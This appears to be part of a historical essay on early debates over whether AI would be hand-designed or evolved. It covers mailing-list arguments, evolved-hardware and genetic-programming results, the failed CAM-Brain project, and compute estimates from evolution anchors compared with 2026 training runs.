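W. Daniel Hillis came to a similar view of engineering through building computers. He co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in the hope of making a machine that thinks. At first he believed that engineers could build each piece of intelligence separately. In *SOMETHING THAT GOES BEYOND OURSELVES* (Hillis, 1996), he still thought this possible in principle but guessed that it would take 300 years.

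Hillis saw a problem with how engineers manage complexity. They divide a machine into modules and agree how the modules will connect. One team would divide the vision module into colour and depth, the depth team would divide its module again, and so on until tens of thousands of people were working on modules. The brain is probably not that neatly partitioned, and its parts interact in ways that don't follow such a hierarchy. Hillis wanted a thinking machine in his lifetime, so he turned to evolution.

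Sandberg (2001) accepted that hardware was improving faster than software, but pointed out that Leitl was assuming software would stay poor until a sudden leap. In 2001 it was cheaper to buy a faster computer than to improve a slow program. If chips stopped getting faster for a while, companies would have a strong economic reason to write better programs. On this view, the waste that Leitl complained about was a result of prices, and was weak evidence of what programmers could do if they had to.

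Sandberg also doubted that the industry would ignore a method that measurably improved software. Leitl answered that few people will invest in something that pays off decades later, and that computing was much more subject to fashion than its practitioners admitted. In the same message he conceded that getting artificial evolution started might itself take "several decades of hard work". If both routes need decades, the slow progress of ordinary software doesn't show which will finish first.

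The comparison with ordinary software was also somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who wanted his AI to learn most of what it knew. When Leitl dismissed Yudkowsky's design in May 2000, he said he had not read it yet and would do so after a deadline.

### Designing without a map

Leitl had a deeper reason for expecting programmers to fail. In May 2001 he described design as a search through the space of possible designs. Someone with "a very good map" of that space can head straight for a good design, but he thought nobody had such a map for minds. Without one, people have to combine brute force with hunches and pursue whatever seems to be an improvement.

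Leitl cited Intel's x86 processors, which many people had designed rationally but, in his opinion, badly. Two years earlier, he had claimed that evolution in a test tube "runs rings around" attempts to design molecules rationally. He was also impressed by small circuits evolved on reconfigurable chips, which were much more compact than a human designer's. In May 2000, though, he admitted that this did not yet work for highly complex tasks.

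Sandberg considered that limitation decisive. He thought evolutionary algorithms were "great for specialised modules" but poor when a problem is ill-defined, or so complex that small changes to a candidate have erratic effects. He had tried to evolve mutation functions, the rules that determine how offspring differ from their parents, and found it very hard. The right rule depends on the problem, and he thought no good rule exists for arbitrary, complex and ill-defined problems. He had seen no evidence that more computing power would make up for a missing algorithm.

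The success of natural evolution did not change his mind, because life "only had to solve the problem of adapting to staying alive". He thought everything else was largely random experimentation. Breeding intelligence is harder because it requires a way to score intelligence, and an early program that is slightly closer to general intelligence may not do anything noticeably better.

Sandberg also did not expect anyone to get a mind by evolving good modules and stringing them together. He thought joining them was the hard part and would not be easy to evolve. Hugo de Garis's plans for an evolved brain support him on this, because even de Garis, a champion of evolution, left the joining to human designers. In an email forwarded to the list, de Garis (2000) described combining 64,000 evolved modules of 1,000 neurons each, or 64 million neurons in all. Several dozen "evolutionary engineers" would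 specify what each module should do, and "brain architects" would provide the overall design. Only the circuits inside each module would be evolved, and de Garis had no idea how the evolved circuits worked. He called fitting the modules together his "biggest challenge" and had no experience of it yet.

Sullivan objected that Leitl was searching at the wrong level. A child learning chess may try to move a piece anywhere, a chess program searches only legal moves, and a grandmaster considers only good ones. All three try things and keep what works, but the grandmaster wastes far less effort. In a second post that day, Sullivan cited the mistakes people make when they reproduce a chess position from memory. Ordinary players put a piece one square off, which looks similar but may change the game completely. Grandmasters make mistakes that look bigger but preserve more of the balance between the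 two sides. Sullivan inferred that grandmasters think in higher-level concepts, and he expected selection among concepts to be much faster than selection among random bits.

Leitl replied that he did not know what grandmasters actually explore, as opposed to what they say they explore. To get a good chess player, he would evolve neural networks that took an image of the board as input and played one another over many generations. He conceded that nobody had the hardware for this or knew how to evolve such networks, so the question was "moot".

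His views on how much evolution depends on its builders had also changed. In 1999 he had written that once a good "evolvable nucleus" was running, the initial conditions would not affect the final result. By 2001 he thought random programs could evolve practically forever and produce nothing if the initial parameters were wrong. He still blamed the poor results of the time on the way researchers set up their experiments. But if the set-up has to be right, evolving a mind also requires some prior understanding, though perhaps much less detailed than designing one does.

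### Robust creatures and brittle programs

Leitl thought evolved systems were robust and engineered ones brittle. One bug can crash a whole program, sometimes only under an unusual combination of conditions, whereas an animal usually keeps going. In 2001 he illustrated this by asking Sandberg to imagine a dog that behaves perfectly but suddenly crashes when it runs over a certain pattern of tiles while the sun shines on it at a certain angle.

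Hillis used a similar comparison to defend programs that nobody understands. He had evolved programs that put words in alphabetical order more efficiently than any he could have written, and he could not explain how they worked. When people said it would be frightening to let such a program fly an aeroplane, he replied that a human pilot is the product of much the same process. He trusted the pilot more than the aeroplane, which many very clever engineers had designed precisely.

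In the 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that human designs are fragile, since they tend to be long chains in which every link has to hold. But he blamed this on the designers, who work slowly and can attend to only one thing at a time. As Yudkowsky understood him, Leitl thought design would be fragile at every level of intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to avoid this problem.

He compared human designs to Lego structures, which have a clear overall plan but weak joints. He compared evolution's designs to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters, which is beautiful and much stronger at any given point, but upside down. A real intelligence would get both the plan and the details right.

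This is a good answer to the claim that design is inherently fragile, but it is less help to someone writing the first AI. That person will be a human with all the faults Yudkowsky listed, and the program has to work despite the resulting flaws until it is intelligent enough to repair them.

Leitl and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen much later. Leitl argued that a civilisation of identical minds would be unstable, because a chance error in one copy could turn it into something that spread "like a brush fire". Yudkowsky replied that defences could easily keep up, because the complexity of the attacks that mutation can produce grows only with the logarithm of computing power. This is presumably because each additional bit in a pattern doubles the number of random tries needed to find it. Even 10³⁰ tries would be expected to find a particular pattern of only about 100 bits.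 But that applies only to pure chance. If a fragment of code copied itself slightly better than its neighbours, selection could build on it, as in Mitchell's example with eight bits.

The two men also disagreed about whether there would be deliberate attacks. Leitl expected many minds with conflicting goals. Yudkowsky believed at the time that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on an objective morality, so he expected no competition.

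Sullivan had a more practical objection to evolved robustness. One of the best-known evolved circuits, built on a chip that software can rewire, worked only within a small range of temperatures. It also seemed to rely on a part that was not connected to the rest. Sullivan wondered whether anyone had repeated the experiment under normal working conditions, and whether the result would then look more like an ordinary circuit.

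Leitl didn't know, but he thought the fault lay in the experiment. The researchers had assumed that all chips are identical and run under the same conditions. If they had varied the temperature and picked a chip at random for each test, they would have removed the bias. That is a reasonable defence of evolution as a method, but it is incompatible with the claim that evolved systems are robust in general. They are robust to whatever varied while they were evolving, and animals evolved under widely varying conditions for a very long time.

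### Could an evolved mind improve itself?

Sullivan doubted that a Singularity would follow even if evolution produced a mind first. The builders would have "a cryptic mess of intelligent code". They could experiment on it more easily than on a human brain, but neither they nor the AI could easily modify it. He expected rapid progress only from an AI with a coherent high-level structure, because a single change could have a large effect and the AI could explore the possible designs quickly.

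He also imagined an evolved AI complaining to its makers that its mind was as badly organised as theirs, when it had expected modular, understandable parts and the ability to merge memories with its copies. It could not even make a backup, because its mind depended on the quirks of one piece of silicon.

Leitl answered that a large population of these cryptic minds would be working on their own code and the hardware it ran on. He expected them to be excellent physicists, since much of physics is symbol manipulation, which humans did not evolve to do. They could also add hardware without the limits on size and energy that biology imposes on brains. He expected humans to play a minor role at first and then rapidly become insignificant.

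Leitl did not explain how a mind that cannot understand its own code would improve it, except by more evolution. But an evolved AI of human ability could design a new mind instead. Yudkowsky had made this point about enhanced humans in 1998, when he expected them simply to create AIs because he thought it "easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one". Sullivan's objection therefore gives a reason to expect a delay, and perhaps a change of method, but it doesn't rule out an evolved mind coming first and then designing its successor.

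In February 2002 Leitl asked how a designed AI could improve itself if its makers forbade it to use evolutionary methods. Some changes would show their effects only decades later, and the AI would not have the computing power to predict those effects. Presumably it would have to find such changes by trial and error rather than by reasoning.

In September 2000, Leitl also predicted that an AI that kept rewriting itself would end up evolving, regardless of what its makers intended. Darwin, he wrote, "really really wants to come in through every back door" (Leitl 2000). Yudkowsky had rejected a similar claim in 1998, arguing that an AI that neither reproduces nor mutates randomly is not evolving in his sense of the term. He was right about a single AI that changes itself deliberately, but selection occurs again if there are many differing copies and some spread more than others.

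### Kurzweil's way between the two

In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Ray Kurzweil argued that people would create human intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain and using its methods. He rejected programming it "link by link", as the makers of Cyc were trying to do. He also rejected evolving it with one huge genetic algorithm, because he agreed with Lanier that the algorithm would get stuck at a local maximum.

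Kurzweil thought this feasible because the brain's initial design is fairly small. He put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million without its repetitions, which was smaller than Microsoft Word. He estimated that describing the brain's connections, of which there are about 100 trillion, would take a million times more information than the genome contains. Like Edelman, he concluded that the wiring must largely organise itself. A builder would need to discover how it does so, and the machine could then form its own connections.

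He expected the work to cover hundreds of brain regions with different methods, many of them self-organising. A program that did the same job as a whole cluster of neurons could often do it with much less computation, so researchers would not have to simulate every neuron. He predicted that $1,000 would buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, and that the software would be ready around 2030.

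Copying the brain, if it worked, would avoid most of the objections on both sides. Builders would have a working example to follow and would not need to find a scoring rule for general intelligence. But this depends on whether people can understand the brain. Leitl had warned that humans come without a manual and did not evolve to be understandable to themselves. He also suspected that researchers who looked closely enough at the brain would find an evolutionary algorithm running in it.

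The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related objection in an undated essay for Edge. He cited the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's rule that building a circuit with a certain behaviour is usually easier than working out how an existing circuit produces it. Moravec therefore expected brain simulation to be too slow to "win the race". Nobody had built a human-level mind by working down from conscious reasoning either.

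He preferred a path that evolution had already taken. Robot makers would build machines comparable to simple vertebrates, then to more advanced ones, and customers would select among them by buying the ones that worked. Human foresight would allow bigger and quicker steps than natural evolution had. Where foresight failed, "Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

By the end of the decade, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought neuroscience had begun to supply the kind of map Leitl said was missing. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he saw the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" and took the evidence that it uses reinforcement learning as a good hint that an AGI could use it too. Each such hint narrowed the range of designs known to include one that works.

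Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could do the cortex's job. He did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex in time to help. His most likely date for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. His forecast fits the emergent route in the broad sense, since learning would produce most of the finished mind, but it hardly supports genetic algorithms in particular.

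### How many critics were there?

Of these people, only Leitl argued directly against Yudkowsky both that hand-written AI would fail and that evolved AI would probably arrive before uploads. J. R. Molloy, on the same list, agreed with Leitl about the method. Hillis had similar reasons for preferring evolution to engineering, but gave them four years before SIAI existed. De Garis divided the work between evolution and human architects, Moravec wanted trial and error to supplement insight, and Kurzweil and Legg looked mainly to the brain. Several critics doubted that anyone would write a mind by hand, but there is much less evidence that a group of them expected evolution in particular to come first.

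A few signs suggest that such views were more widespread. MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* told a general audience that some technologists wanted to design an AI cleverer than humans, while others preferred evolutionary search. It said that designed systems offered predictability and control but broke easily and had "conquered only simple problems so far". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls a would-be AGI builder who had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms until the two of them talked, though this is an opponent's account of one unnamed person.

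Posts to a list don't measure opinion as a survey would, because the people who wrote most are overrepresented. Even on this list, Sandberg and Sullivan thought Leitl expected too much of evolution. Legg warned in 2009 that few AGI researchers spent time arguing on the internet. He said most of those he knew were almost absent from it and avoided mentioning AGI even in their papers, for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. He described the members of the AGI list as "a very particular subset of the area".

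### Expecting it and wanting it

Leitl defended evolution stubbornly, but he thought an evolved AI would be "a very dangerous thing to build indeed". When Sullivan asked him why anyone should aspire to be the bungling creator of such a mind, Leitl told him to ask Kurzweil, Yudkowsky or Goertzel. He himself was interested only in "incremental patches to the human condition".

He even thought Yudkowsky was right to avoid evolutionary algorithms, because their product was extremely unlikely to be friendly. He did not find Yudkowsky very threatening, because he did not believe in Yudkowsky's method. In October 2000 he wrote that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" as long as Yudkowsky did not acquire enormous amounts of hardware and try to breed a superintelligence on it.

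In March 2002 Leitl called AI inevitable in the long run. He objected to anyone building a seed AI that could take off while humans were still so vulnerable, and he wanted to use the time before AI arrived to make them less so.

Molloy, by contrast, expected evolved AI and wanted it, writing "The sooner the better" in answer to Leitl (Molloy, 2000). He did not trust artificial intelligence, but he trusted humans even less, and thought that people could cull any AIs that turned out unfriendly. Hillis was trying to evolve a thinking machine and found the prospect "both frightening and exciting". Kurzweil expected profound new dangers along with the benefits, and saw the development as a continuation of evolution. People who agreed about which route would work could therefore still disagree about whether to take it.

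Wilson, who favoured design, conceded in 2005 that brute force, neuroscience or luck might be enough to build AGI, and this worried him. He wrote that he and SIAI would "sleep a lot safer at night" if design were the only way. They feared that a route other than design would work and produce a mind hostile to human goals.

Wilson thought SIAI had made a strong case against the safety of a mind copied closely from the brain. He also believed that rational design was a better way to build AGI even apart from safety, but said that publicly this was only an opinion. The designers could therefore lose the argument about speed and still keep safety as their main reason for wanting a design.

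By 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that AI designed for safety would probably not come first. In a conversation that October, published in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He added that people who had thought about safety from the beginning would build a very different architecture.

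## What could artificial evolution do, and how much computing would a mind need?

Leitl based his case for evolution mainly on what it had done in nature. Artificial evolution had a much shorter record. By 2003 it had produced a few designs that matched or beat an expert's, but nothing resembling a mind. Leitl blamed this partly on slow computers. Whether he was right depends on how much computing an evolved mind would need, which several people have since tried to estimate.

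### A circuit its maker could not explain

The evolved circuit that Sullivan criticised to Leitl seems to be one by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson used a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. He evolved the circuit in a corner of the chip with 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took signals from.

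The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. The cells had to measure that time using only their effects on one another, which many people thought was impossible.

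Thompson started with 50 random strings and used a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm. In each generation he copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a 70% chance of crossover and an average of 2.7 flipped bits per string. He loaded every string into the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 tests took more than two weeks.

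He had put work into the scoring, though. His earlier experiments checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a digital "one", and they failed because small improvements earned nothing. He also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that passed its input straight through would score zero, because otherwise the population got stuck on such circuits.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the slower tone, but 300 generations later that steady output had given way to a strange waveform that was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

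To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells were left. Some of these had no connection that could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one cell severely disrupted the circuit, even though its output went nowhere. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he had not established which.

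A human engineer would avoid such effects, because predicting them would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit. Engineers work in modules, as Hillis described, and limit how the modules affect each other. Thompson's procedure selected circuits only by their output, so the circuits could use anything the chip happened to do. Thompson thought a human designer would need considerably more silicon for the same job, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

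This supports Leitl's claim that evolution can get more out of hardware than programmers do. But the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range to which the population had been exposed. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output flickered for one tone, and when he cooled it to 23.5°C, it flickered for the other. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

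Thompson's proposed remedy, much like the one Leitl later gave Sullivan, was to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. The tests could run in parallel, so they would not slow evolution down. Thompson thought success likely but not certain, since nobody can expose a circuit to every combination of conditions.

### Checkers, patents and digital organisms

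When Leitl proposed evolving neural networks to play chess, Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel had already done something similar for checkers, described in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001). They began with 15 random neural networks, each of which rated board positions. Every network produced one offspring with random changes to its roughly 5,000 connection strengths, and all 30 played a few games each. A win added one point, a draw added nothing, and a loss subtracted two. The 15 networks with the highest totals survived. The networks received no information about which games they had won.

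After 840 generations, which took about six months on a desktop computer, Chellapilla and Fogel entered their best checkers network on a gaming website under the name Blondie24. It played 165 games and was rated above 99% of the site's players. They had given it the rules, the number of pieces on each side and a standard program for looking several moves ahead, but no advice on strategy. But Chinook, a checkers program that a team of programmers had built by hand with a large library of endgames, had won the man-machine world title in 1994, before evolution had produced an expert-level player.

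John Koza of Stanford worked on a much larger scale. In his method, genetic programming, the candidates are programs with a branching structure, and crossover swaps a branch of one for a branch of another. To design an electronic filter, for example, he evolved programs that grew a full circuit from a very simple one. A simulator then tested how closely the circuit matched the desired response. Koza and colleagues counted 36 "human-competitive" results in *Genetic Programming IV* (2003). Of these, 21 duplicated or infringed previously patented inventions, and two were new inventions that they considered patentable.

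Koza's results were much stronger evidence than toy problems. But a simulator can score a filter precisely enough to distinguish a slightly better one from a slightly worse one. Sandberg had said evolutionary algorithms were good at well-defined, specialised problems, so the results fit his view as well as they fit Leitl's.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami studied evolution with a less helpful score. They used Avida, which resembles Tierra but also gives programs extra running time if they perform certain logical operations. The hardest operation compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. The shortest version the researchers could write took 19 instructions. Each population started with a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logical operations.

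When eight simpler operations were rewarded as well as the hardest, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest one, compared with none of 50 when only the hardest was rewarded. This agrees with Yudkowsky's argument about the eye, that evolution needs a path of useful steps. But he stated the requirement a little too strictly, because some mutations that were harmful when they first appeared later became part of the finished feature. Anyone who wanted to evolve a mind this way would have to know which simpler abilities to reward, and in 2003 nobody had such a list for general intelligence.

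### The brain that de Garis did not finish

Hugo de Garis made the most ambitious attempt to build a mind from evolved parts. In the title of a 1993 paper, which Thompson cites, he promised an artificial brain with "a million neural net modules". He worked on this project, CAM-Brain, at the ATR research institute in Kyoto, and aimed for a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to use the brain to control a robot kitten. An American engineer, Michael Korkin, built him a machine to evolve the modules quickly, using chips from the same family as Thompson's.

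By the time de Garis wrote his email in 2000, the plan had shrunk to 64 million neurons and he had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001. Nobody ever assembled the modules into a working brain or used one to control the robot kitten.

The money ran out before the project had tested fitting the modules together, so it doesn't show that evolved modules cannot form a mind. De Garis had called fitting them together his biggest challenge, but the project had spent about eight years on what goes inside them. Evolving single modules faster would not have helped much with combining them.

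### Why artificial evolution stalled

Leitl thought the researchers of 2001 didn't have "real evolutionary algorithms" yet. Their populations were tiny and ran for too few generations, because computers were slow and scoring each candidate took a long time. In Thompson's experiment, for example, five-second tests took up almost all of the two weeks. Leitl hoped that reconfigurable chips would relieve some of these bottlenecks.

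Leitl thought a deeper problem was that researchers chose the mutation rule by hand and then kept it fixed. In nature, the ways genomes mutate have themselves evolved, and so has the code that turns a genome into a body. Leitl's example was that a mutation can move a limb to another part of an animal without turning it into a random mass of tissue. In most artificial systems, a comparable change would break something. Biologists call a population's capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability, and Leitl argued that artificial systems had very little of it.

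He also thought that evolution in nature had produced genomes that can change a great deal without harm. A population can then spread out along long chains of harmless mutations until one of its members is close to something better. Thompson's strings of 1,800 bits show how much this could help. Suppose an improvement requires three particular bits to flip. If one or two of the flips would ruin the circuit, all three must happen at once, and there are about 970 million possible sets of three. If the first two flips do no harm, the population can collect them one at a time, and each particular flip turns up roughly once in 1,800 random single changes. (Some lines will lose a flip again before they gain the next, so the real saving is smaller.)

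Leitl concluded that researchers were doing little more than a "weakly biased random search", and that "we must first learn to evolve". He expected a system with enough resources to keep finding better ways to code its own variations, perhaps in several sudden transitions. He admitted this was "pure speculation" and complained that nobody seemed to be testing it.

The record only partly fits Leitl's diagnosis. Koza used populations of hundreds of thousands of candidates or more and still got filters and controllers, not anything more general, so population size was probably not the main obstacle. In Blondie24, the mutation rule did evolve, because each network carried its own settings for how much its connections should change and passed them on with small changes. But Chellapilla and Fogel chose the shape of the network themselves, so Leitl could answer that evolution had not yet had a chance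 to improve the representation.

Leitl's explanation also complicates his own forecast. If a system has to become good at evolving before it can evolve anything clever, that step needs computing beyond what the mind itself requires.

### The cost of running evolution again

One way to estimate the total computing needed is to ask what it would take to repeat evolution on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, did this for the part of evolution that involved nervous systems. An engineer doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, since computers run on electricity. Leaving out microbes greatly reduces the estimate, because more than 10³⁰ of them are alive today, compared with about 10¹⁹ insects.

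They assumed that the expensive part of artificial evolution would be scoring the candidates, which means simulating brains as they develop, learn and act. So they counted neurons:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons per insect, taking the fruit fly as typical | 10⁵ |
| Neurons in all insects | 10²⁴ |
| Neurons in all animals, allowing ten times as many | 10²⁵ |
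| Years of evolution to fit into one year of computing | 10⁹ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10¹⁰ |
| Operations per second for the whole simulation | 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ |

An operation here is one arithmetical step, such as a multiplication. The figure per neuron varies so much because a simulation can include the electrical behaviour of every part of a neuron or can simplify whole groups of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom give the final range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the inputs they list produce 10³⁴ at the low end. They intended the neuron count as a high estimate, since most small insects probably have only a few thousand neurons. Humans hardly affect the count, because there were fewer than 10 million people before agriculture, and their brains held less than a ten-millionth of all the neurons.

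The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. The power of ordinary computers had recently been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. If that rate continued, the fastest supercomputers would reach 10³¹ operations per second in 100 years, 10³⁴ in about 120, and 10⁴⁴ in nearly 190. Buying more machines or running them for longer would help only a little.

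An engineer could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution, however. Natural selection does not favor intelligence for its own sake. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these disadvantages may outweigh the benefits of being smarter. In a very dangerous environment, few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection also goes into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using gradually harder tests, and might be able to judge a candidate without simulating its whole life.

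Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, and knew of no good way to narrow this down. Savings of 25 factors of ten would bring even the top of their range down to 10¹⁹ operations per second, the speed of 1,000 K computers, but savings of 5 would leave even the bottom far out of reach. They also left out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. They expected a simple artificial environment would do, but if evolving a mind requires a physically realistic world, the computing needed could be hopelessly large.

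It is also uncertain where in evolutionary history to start counting. Shane Legg suggested in 2008 that only the period since the first nervous systems matters. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite for the opposing view, argued that some of the important progress came earlier, in the organisation of the genome. This is close to Leitl's point about evolvability. If Baum and Leitl are right, an engineer who starts with the first neurons has to find another way to supply the results of billions of years of earlier evolution.

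### Evolution may have been lucky

All this assumes that evolution on Earth would probably produce intelligence again if somebody reran it. Leitl's best evidence for this was that humans exist. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in using this evidence to judge how hard it is to produce intelligence. They imagined a universe where intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Any civilisation in such a universe would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors, because the planets where intelligence never evolved would have no observers.

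How much weight to give this depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Suppose two possible universes are equally likely at the outset, and each has a million planets with life. Intelligence evolves on every planet in the first, but on only one in the second. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for universes with more observers, so it favours the first by a million to one. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as though you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Observers in both universes are certain to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this finding favours neither.

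The Self-Indication Assumption would therefore rescue Leitl's argument, but some people find it suspicious because it favors the view that intelligence evolves easily with almost no biological evidence. Those who reject the assumption need evidence that our own existence does not guarantee, such as similar abilities that evolved separately. Octopuses became capable learners on a branch that did not lead to humans, and humans could have existed even if octopuses had never become clever. This suggests that at least some of the steps toward human intelligence were not flukes, though it is not evidence about the last step, from clever animals to humans.

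Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence rules out many specific scenarios in which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but not the general possibility that it is. They thought the history of evolution should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible. The remaining possibility matters a lot to an engineer who intends to rerun evolution, because if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even a simulation using all 10⁴⁴ operations per second would almost certainly fail to produce a mind.

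### Cotra's estimate and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used evolution as one of six ways to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that developers would use the methods of 2020. Her median estimates were:

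| Basis of the estimate | Operations for the whole training run |
|---|---|
| What a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁷ |
| A brain-sized neural network, trained on tasks with quick feedback | 10³¹ |
| The amount of information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| A brain-sized network, with feedback after hours to years | 10³⁸ |
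| All the neural activity in evolution since early neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime estimate starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ operations in total. Cotra raised this figure because the methods of 2020 seemed cruder than human learning. She put most weight on the three neural-network estimates.

Cotra's figure for evolution is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom gave a speed for a year-long run. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the range in the earlier table corresponds to totals of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹. Cotra's median is slightly below this range. Critics said it was too low because it covers only the animals' neurons and not their environment. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed such criticisms and tried to replace the neuron count with a thermodynamic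 estimate.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the computing a task needs depends on what the builders know, and that evolution and human researchers work so differently that the amount of computing one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, a forecaster could not convert an amount of computing into a date for AGI without knowing how to build AGI with that much computing, and a forecaster who knew this would not need the biology.

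The objection fits the view of evolution that he had held since 1998. It is convincing against anyone who treats 10⁴¹ as the amount of computing a mind needs. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a more modest use of the estimates, as limits within which the answer probably lies. Evolution is the natural upper limit, because if repeating it would be enough, a cleverer method should not need more computing. The watts example does not refute this use, since an upper limit may be far too high and still be true. But the limit holds only if the estimate includes everything evolution used, and if Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

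The two also disagreed about dates. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner and had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra had been right about how far larger training runs would improve AI, and that most of the challenges to her assumptions had turned out wrong, but judged that her date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right that the date was too late, though Cotra was right that computing power was useful to measure.

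### The training runs of 2026

For comparison with these estimates, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that this figure includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them.

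So training a typical Claude model took at most a tenth of the computing in Cotra's lowest median, and at most 100 times her unadjusted figure for a human childhood and youth. Her estimate for evolution is at least 10¹⁵ times the model's total. Even if Nesov's guess is right, or ten times too low, that gap hardly changes. Training models that write software and prove theorems took a tiny fraction of the computing in any estimate for evolution.

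The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, though, because Claude learned from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced. A fair comparison would also count the computing used in the failed experiments behind each model. And Cotra estimated how much computing developers would need with the methods of 2020, while Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. This last point supports Yudkowsky, who had said that the amount of computing needed depends on what the builders know.

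Yudkowsky had made a related argument in September 1998, replying to Robin Hanson's claim that AIs would be subject to selection, just as humans had been. He said he was happy to use evolution for small components of a mind, because a programmer can run a large breeding population of small things. But he did not find it plausible that anyone would have the computing power "to run a thousand evolving seed AIs" before somebody had enough to build a single one that improved itself.

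At the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, a thousandfold increase in computing power takes about 20 years. The person building one mind would therefore have a long head start if they knew how to build it. Leitl denied that they would know how, so on his view the head start is useless. The thousand candidates also need not require much computing power from the beginning. In nature, nearly all the neurons belonged to simple animals, and an artificial population might likewise consist, until quite late, of simple programs that need little computing power.

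The argument looks stronger with the numbers of 2026. Suppose a developer breeds 1,000 candidates for 500 generations, which is ordinary for a genetic algorithm, and trains each candidate from scratch for 10²⁶ operations. The total is 5 × 10³¹ operations, two billion times less than Cotra's estimate for evolution starting from early neurons. But it is half a million times the computing needed to train one model, and one trained model already does much of what the evolutionists hoped for. Developers who use evolutionary search today mostly let a language model propose changes to short programs, which is much closer to the small components that Yudkowsky had in mind than to Leitl's population of minds.

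## Why did others argue that a working mind could not be designed to behave predictably?

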